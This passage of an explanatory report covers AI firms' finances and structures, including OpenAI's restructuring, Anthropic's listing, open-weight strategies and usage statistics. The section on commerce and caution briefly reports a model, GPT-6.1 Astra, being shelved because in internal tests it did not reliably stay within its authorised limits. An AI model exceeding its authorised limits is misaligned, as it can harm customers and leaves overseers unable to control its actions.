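Investors also influenced OpenAI's legal form. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI first proposed that its non-profit give up control, but dropped that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. It completed the restructuring in October 2025.

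| Period | Form | Who controls it | What investors can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Non-profit | Its own board | It has no investors |
| 2019–2025 | Capped-profit company under the non-profit | The non-profit's board | Up to 100 times their money for the first investors |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation | The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | Unlimited returns on ordinary shares |

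A public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. When OpenAI restructured, its foundation owned about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation kept a safety committee that can stop a release. Under the agreement with Delaware, directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only OpenAI's mission. But the foundation's wealth is now mostly shares in the company, so it too loses money if the committee blocks an important product.

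OpenAI's stated mission also changed. In its 2022 tax return, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2024 tax return omits both "safely" and the clause about financial return. OpenAI has postponed its planned sale of shares to the public until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

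### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a way to enrich themselves. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

In the spring of 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the extent of the change only in 2023, but OpenAI argued that someone so close to its early work should have known much sooner. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

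Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place, but the jury did not decide whether its leaders had broken a promise to donors. Musk had a commercial interest in the case because his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it never had to convert from a charity. Willison (2026) found that the company's first corporate documents gave its purpose as developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit", and both wordings are broad enough to permit almost any product.

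Anthropic grew even faster than OpenAI. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the operating loss for the first half at $693 million, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic also reported a larger loss of $80.7 billion for that half, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

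On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, and it published the prospectus on 26 October. It sold shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The first trade, at $111.50, valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. The price then fell. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a closing price of just over $97, which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

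New shareholders have very little formal power. A single share held jointly by the seven founders always carries 50.1% of the votes. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are specialists in AI safety and public policy, can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the stock because the company must balance their interests against its public purpose.

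Shareholders who can't outvote Anthropic's founders can still sell their shares. A falling share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and to attract staff whom it pays partly in shares. Customers can also leave, and many have no long-term contract. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Suppliers have the firmest claim. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. Including contracts that it can cancel or has only planned could nearly double the total. Yeni Şafak calculates that $417 billion is almost 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and at that rate it is just over six years. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to afford these contracts.

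### Google and Meta

Google and Meta earned large profits from advertising and could support research for years without selling it. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory best known for programs that mastered games. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, in California, and the two often worked on similar problems with separate staff and computers.

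ChatGPT threatened Google's search business. Within weeks of its release, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products, according to the *New York Times*. In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to build its most capable models faster. The new laboratory, Google DeepMind, was led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. It released the first Gemini model that December, and the team responsible for the Gemini app joined it in October 2024. DeepMind had once kept its distance from Google's products, but it was now running one of the most important. The later restrictions on its research papers are consistent with this change.

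In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

Meta founded its AI laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University. Its researchers chose many of their own topics, published freely and gave away tools such as PyTorch, which much of the field still uses. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta set up a separate group to put generative AI into its products, and that group took over Llama from the researchers who had started it. Of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, 11 had left Meta by 2025.

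Llama 4's poor reception in April 2025 led to a larger reorganisation. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company. Wang's division produced Muse Spark, Meta's first closed flagship model.

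At both companies, product work displaced open-ended research, although neither needed to sell models to survive. A developer can therefore feel commercial pressure without depending on AI revenue, because it may fear that a competitor's product will take its users.

### Why some companies give weights away

RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". A company that publishes weights usually hopes to earn money from something else that the model makes more valuable.

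| What the developer hopes to gain | Example | How published weights help |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | NVIDIA's Nemotron | Every copy needs hardware to run on |
| Consulting and software sales | IBM's Granite | A client that builds on IBM's model is less likely to change supplier |
| Cloud customers | Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma | Users get to know the company's models and may rent its servers |
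| Paid access | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | The download advertises the hosted service, and large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot |
| Recruits | DeepSeek | Researchers like their work to be public |
| National influence | Several Chinese developers, OpenAI's gpt-oss | Foreign businesses build on the country's technology |

China supports the last aim with public money. RedMonk says that an $8 billion national fund helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but asks how far this support will go as costs rise. The subsidy probably matters more to a start-up such as Moonshot than to Alibaba, which can fund training from its other businesses.

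Commercial motives affect what developers publish and when. NVIDIA and IBM gain most from models that many customers can run, so they have good reason to publish small ones. OpenAI sells access to its best model and publishes weaker ones that compete with it less. Chinese developers typically release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release them at all. RedMonk thinks these delays used to allow time for safety reviews but are now more often commercial, because the developer is the only seller until the weights come out. A two-week delay can serve both purposes, as it may have for GLM-5.3.

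### NVIDIA buys the main distributor

Most published models reach their users through Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. TechRadar's *The planets aligned* divides the price into $11.9 billion for the company and about $1 billion in shares to keep its staff. The sale still needs regulators' approval, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) says the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027.

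*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies annual sales of only about $150 million. NVIDIA is presumably paying for the site's position. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it to find, compare and run over three million models, and running them requires chips.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that in 2025 he turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA that would have valued the company at $7 billion. When NVIDIA later acquired Hugging Face, Delangue made the first approach, according to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*).

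Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every developer's models and that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to use it. But NVIDIA could still favour its own chips, for instance by making sure that popular models run fastest on them, as commentators quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) point out. Rival chipmakers such as AMD use the site to test their hardware and may now hesitate to rely on it. Another site could host the same files, but it would have to attract the same users.

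Ownership already affects how closed models are distributed. OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from the programming tool Cursor in November 2026, because SpaceX had bought the tool's maker and OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would honour the contract. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models. Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion under its computing contracts, so both companies gain in several ways when Claude sells well and would both suffer if it didn't. The International Monetary Fund fears that disappointing AI profits would lower share prices, make debts harder to repay and wipe out revenue that companies have promised one another.

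### Does commerce weaken caution?

Several insiders believe or fear that offering products leads AI companies to give safety less priority. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November 2026 that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These people know the companies well, but most are anonymous, and their fears about future decisions are weaker evidence than the reported cut in testing time.

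AI companies have a strong financial reason to keep releasing models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. Prices also fall quickly. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic reduced the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A company that released nothing for six months would have to sell ageing models against better and cheaper ones. It could lose a great deal of revenue, though not 80%, because many customers would stay with the models they had. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its safety measures might make it slower than less careful competitors.

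Anthropic's bills would continue during a pause. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Three months would cost $9.3 billion, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If it paused only training, it would waste less, because it could use many of the same chips to serve customers.

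The clearest case of a company relaxing a formal safeguard is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, notes that Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that investors asked for the change. Competition could explain it equally well, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to others that continue.

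Other decisions in 2026 went against the companies' immediate commercial interests. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months and gave up military business over surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

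These decisions show that companies with customers don't always put sales first, but not how often these companies released something that a more cautious developer would have held back. Caution may also have served their commercial interests, since a model that exceeds its instructions could harm customers and lead to lawsuits. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation.

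Defenders of selling products add that revenue pays for safety work. Researchers who want to study the most capable models need access to them, and building them costs far more than OpenAI's donors ever gave. When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei said that the money strengthened the company's resolve and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But the same revenue pays for more powerful models, which create more safety work. Total spending on safety is therefore of little use as a measure unless one also knows whether it is keeping up with the models' abilities.

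A developer without commercial pressure isn't necessarily more careful. A Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek for years, so the company had little need to earn money from its models. It still released V3.2 in 2025 with documentation that mentioned no safety tests. OpenAI did delay GPT-2's release for nine months when it had no product, but it lost no sales by waiting.

Anthropic, at least, could afford to stop for a while. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing added another $79 billion. Its largest computing contract costs $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. Competition is a stronger obstacle than money. Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that, unless competitors slow down too, the company is committed to only one part of Amodei's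 plan for slowing AI development, which is admitting outside evaluators.

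## How does the form of release affect who uses AI?

Releasing a model makes it available, but people still have to find it, learn what it is good for and fit it into their work. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from availability to regular, productive use. In an accounting firm, for example, a model is available once the firm can buy or download it. First use is when an accountant tries it, and regular use is when she opens it most days. Her work has changed when she checks reports the model drafted instead of writing them herself. The firm's output has changed only if it then serves more clients, makes fewer mistakes or charges less.

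The form of release largely determines whether a model is available, but it has less influence on each later stage. There is also less evidence about the later stages, because companies automatically count accounts and downloads but have no similar count of improvements in users' work.

A model's availability alone is a poor guide to who benefits from it. Few organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, but Mozilla used it to find flaws in Firefox and then fixed them, which benefited everyone who updated the browser. Few people can run Kimi K3, even though anyone may download it.

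### How many people use ChatGPT?

ChatGPT, a public hosted product, is the best-documented case of regular use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had more than 100 million weekly users one year after its launch in November 2022 and almost 350 million after two years. By the end of July 2025 it had more than 700 million, equal to nearly 10% of the world's adults. The reported figure for September 2026 is 1.2 billion.

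These figures count accounts and browsers, so someone with two email addresses counts twice. They also count someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. Message numbers are a better guide to regular use. In June 2025, people on consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. That averages fewer than four a day for each of the roughly 700 million weekly users. People also sent more messages the longer they had been using ChatGPT, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute to better models and to users gradually finding new uses.

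To find out what people used it for, the researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of training, said they were under 18, or were not logged in. No researcher read the messages. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked this sorting against people's judgements on a public collection of chats. For about 130,000 users, they also compared use with occupation and education. An outside company held the occupation and education records and released totals only for groups of at least 100 people.

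The share of messages that were probably related to paid work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. About 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% were about programming.

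The study excludes ChatGPT's business plans and all use of OpenAI's models through the API, so it misses a lot of work-related use, especially programming. The falling work share therefore doesn't show that people were abandoning ChatGPT at work. Six of the seven researchers also held posts at OpenAI, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the messages are private. But no survey could have produced counts this detailed, since people remember their habits badly.

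### Do firms produce more?

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about AI. It used to ask whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes in autumn 2025. It then began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. Over the next eight months, the share answering yes to the new question rose to 22%, so actual growth was much slower than the jump suggests. The survey counts firms, most of which are small, and a firm where one person uses a chatbot counts as much as one that has reorganised around AI.

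*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Managers' reports of profit effects are rough estimates, and a real gain may not raise profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and competition forces them all to lower prices, customers benefit and profits stay the same.

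Software is easier to measure because programmers leave records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The gap between the first two figures could arise if writing code takes 36 of every 100 hours needed for a release, and testing, review and planning take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13, so a release takes 77 hours and the team produces about 30% more of them. Separately, downloads may not have risen to match because people didn't want more software.

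None of these figures separates open from closed models. But if testing and review hold a team back, it will gain little from being able to download the model that writes its code.

### Counting downloads

Nobody can count the users of a model that people run on their own machines, so researchers count downloads from Hugging Face instead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models, which had been downloaded 2.04 billion times by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of those downloads. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads in summer 2025.

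*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covered every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image generators, from June 2020 to August 2025, and found a much smaller Chinese lead among recent models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a larger lead from the same project's figures. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, as the Manhattan Institute cites it, falls in between.

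| Count | What it covers | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created from August 2024 to August 2025, with repeats removed | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models in 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

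The results differ mainly because of the counting rules. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and ignore models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. They also list unaffiliated people and online communities separately from countries, and these two groups account for more than half the downloads of recent models. Many of them repackage other developers' models, so a repackaged copy of Qwen may not count as Chinese. One community that does this had 16.4% of the downloads. The Decoder's figures probably include repeat downloads, since its total for China alone is 2.7 billion, more than the 2.2 billion in the researchers' entire cleaned dataset.

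Download counts in company announcements need the same care. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), Qwen's figure covers all platforms, while Google's and Meta's cover only Hugging Face in 2026. Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face that year, so its lead over Meta there was about nine to one, rather than thirteen to one.

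### Why downloads are not users

Download counts can overstate how much people use a model. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, and software makes many of these requests automatically. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests kept fetching a small, old Meta model that hardly anyone used. Counts can also be too low, because a company may download a model once, store it and serve a million customers from that copy. Someone who uses Kimi K3 through a host adds nothing to the total.

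National download totals are weak evidence about who uses frontier models, because they mostly reflect small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Lambert and Brand say that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises Hugging Face's summer report, models below one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and models above 100 billion account for 1%.

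A large model can also become popular without many downloads. Xiaomi released the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. By January it handled 27.2% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, but Lambert and Brand found no comparable rise in its downloads.

Downloads and the variants built from them are better evidence of which models developers build on. In February 2026, 69% of the new variants that Lambert and Brand tracked were based on Qwen. A South Korean think tank found that 49.3% of 1,845 models that local accounts published between January and August were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. But publishing a variant doesn't mean that anyone uses it. Wallstreetcn reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer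 than 200 lifetime downloads.

### Why do buyers pay more for closed models?

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied buyers on OpenRouter, where customers can switch between models without rewriting their software. MIT Sloan reports that from May to September 2025, closed models handled nearly 80% of tokens and took nearly 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open ones. Nagle's summary, the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, says closed models cost about six times as much as competing open ones.

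Nagle and Yue looked for cases where buyers paid for a closed model although a cheaper open model scored better on benchmarks. Moving that use to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. If the whole market behaved like OpenRouter, buyers would have saved about $25 billion in 2025. This extrapolation is bold because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, and Nagle says its customers are unusually willing to use open models.

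The researchers suggest that habit, trust in familiar brands, the cost of switching and lack of information keep people using closed models. ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* likewise reports limited uptake of open models despite similar performance. But some buyers may know of weaknesses in open models that public benchmarks miss. GLM-5.2, for example, did much worse on CAISI's private coding test than its public scores suggested. Customers may also pay for speed, reliability or support, or may be unable to use a Chinese supplier.

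Labour costs make small differences in quality valuable. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, the open model saves $1.63 on a task that uses a million tokens. But two minutes of work by an employee who costs $60 an hour cost $2, so the closed model is cheaper overall if it saves her two minutes of corrections. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that closed developers have started with the most valuable office work, while he expects the open-model economy to grow more slowly, as AI spreads more widely.

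Prices per token can exaggerate the saving too. The South Korean think tank found that Chinese models' output cost about a thirty-fourth as much per token as the top models' output, but a complete benchmark run cost about a quarter as much. The cheaper models presumably needed more tokens to finish the same tasks.

### The change in 2026

Open models' share of use on OpenRouter has since risen sharply. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, puts it at 69.1% of tokens in a 2026 snapshot. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted eight open-weight models among the platform's ten most-used in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The share is lower on Vercel, a platform for running web applications, where open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

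| Period | Platform | What was counted | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | Tokens | About 20% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | Requests | Nearly a third |
| 2026 snapshot | OpenRouter | Tokens, for models identified as open or closed | 69.1% |
| August 2026 | OpenRouter | The ten most-used models | Eight of ten |

This is partly because businesses have begun to watch their AI spending. 龙 cites a UBS report from June that about 60% of companies had limited it in some way. Many now use "routing", in which software sends simple tasks to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, also says that companies decide task by task whether to pay for a closed model. A company can therefore use both open and closed models, and open models can gain share without anyone leaving Anthropic or OpenAI.

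Open models' share of spending can also be much smaller than their share of tokens. If closed models still cost six to eight times as much per token, they would account for roughly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter but only 31% of tokens.

Use on OpenRouter is not typical of AI use in general. Tunguz (2025) found that role-play, in which the model acts as a fictional character, made up 80% of DeepSeek's tokens there in November 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Shares of tokens and messages are not directly comparable, and role-play conversations can be very long, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

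National rankings based on the platform are also incomplete. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens in the week of 5 October 2026 and American ones 19 trillion. The platform's total was 172 trillion, about 66 trillion more than these two figures combined. The sums suggest that the national totals cover only the ten or so most-used models. The totals also leave out people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, as most users of American models do.

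### Low-income countries

A free hosted chatbot is the easiest way for someone with little money to use frontier AI, because it needs only a phone and a connection. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use grew faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones in the year to mid-2025, though fast growth from a low starting point can still leave a wide gap. OpenAI says that access to AI should be treated as a basic right, but its free service depends on the company remaining willing to pay for it and on what the American government allows.

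Cheap hosting of open models matters more to local developers, who pay for every request. At the average prices that Nagle and Yue found, a tutoring service that used a billion tokens a month would pay $1,860 for closed models and $230 for open ones. That difference matters far more to a developer whose pupils pay a dollar or two each than to an American bank. Price also matters to busy services in richer countries. Global Times cites a South Korean start-up that mostly uses Chinese models where traffic is heavy.

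Open weights can widen access even for people who never download them. Alibaba distributes Qwen to businesses in South-east Asia and Africa through its own cloud, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*. Unlike hosted products, small open models work without an internet connection, but they are much less capable than a free chatbot.

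### Sensitive data

Organisations that can't let their data leave their own systems need open-weight models. Hugging Face (2026) notes that public bodies can also fine-tune these models on local data under their own country's laws.

Organisations that want this kind of privacy still have to accept weaker performance. Tom's Hardware, using Mozilla's data, reports that the best open model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the overall leader on a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on a single accelerator scores about 23 points below. The usual estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months compares only hosted services, so it understates the gap for an organisation with one server. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, says the largest ones are open but most people who have them can't run them.

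A hosted product with strict contract terms will satisfy some of these organisations. Others can process patient records with a local model and send questions that aren't sensitive to a stronger hosted one. Neither arrangement helps if an organisation needs the stronger model to process the sensitive records.

### Small languages

The developer of a hosted model decides how much effort to put into each language, and a language with few paying speakers may get little. With open weights, the speakers or their government can adapt the model themselves. Singapore's Sea-Lion, a family of models for South-east Asian languages, now builds on Qwen, and Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 builds on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten's model had public funding, and outsiders discovered its DeepSeek base by inspecting its configuration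 files.

Singapore and Japan, however, have money, engineers and plenty of written material. Fine-tuning needs examples, and a language with few books or websites can't supply many. Published weights let a community improve a model without asking its developer, but somebody still has to collect the text, pay for the training and maintain the result. In some languages the hosted product may remain better because its underlying model is much larger.

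### Release, price, ease of use and skills

ChatGPT's launch shows that AI use can grow rapidly without a more open form of release. Almost anyone in a supported country could already pay to use OpenAI's language models through its API, but use grew rapidly only after the company offered a similar model on a free chat page. OpenAI kept the weights closed throughout. The model had improved somewhat, but the main differences were that people no longer had to pay or write code.

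Prices vary widely within each form of release as well. 龙 reports that Anthropic's closed models cost from $5 to $50 per million output tokens in the summer of 2026. The free version of ChatGPT costs users less than any downloaded model that needs a new computer. Publishing weights lowers prices mainly by letting several hosts compete, though that had little immediate effect on the price of Kimi K3.

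Open release alone also can't explain the rise of open models on OpenRouter. Buyers there could already choose open models in 2025 and mostly didn't. By 2026, those models were much more capable, and customers were more worried about costs. But openness made the low prices and the choice of hosts possible, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

People with the same access to AI use it differently because their skills and habits differ. Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in well-paid professional jobs were much more likely to use ChatGPT for work. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Among active users whose names suggested a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first months after release, but 48% did by June 2025. ChatGPT was a public hosted product the whole time, so the form of release can't explain that change.

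A good test would compare the same model, at the same price, before and after its developer published the weights. Kimi K3 comes close, because Moonshot sold access to it before releasing the weights. But Moonshot was short of computing capacity, so publication would have increased K3's use just by letting it run on more computers.
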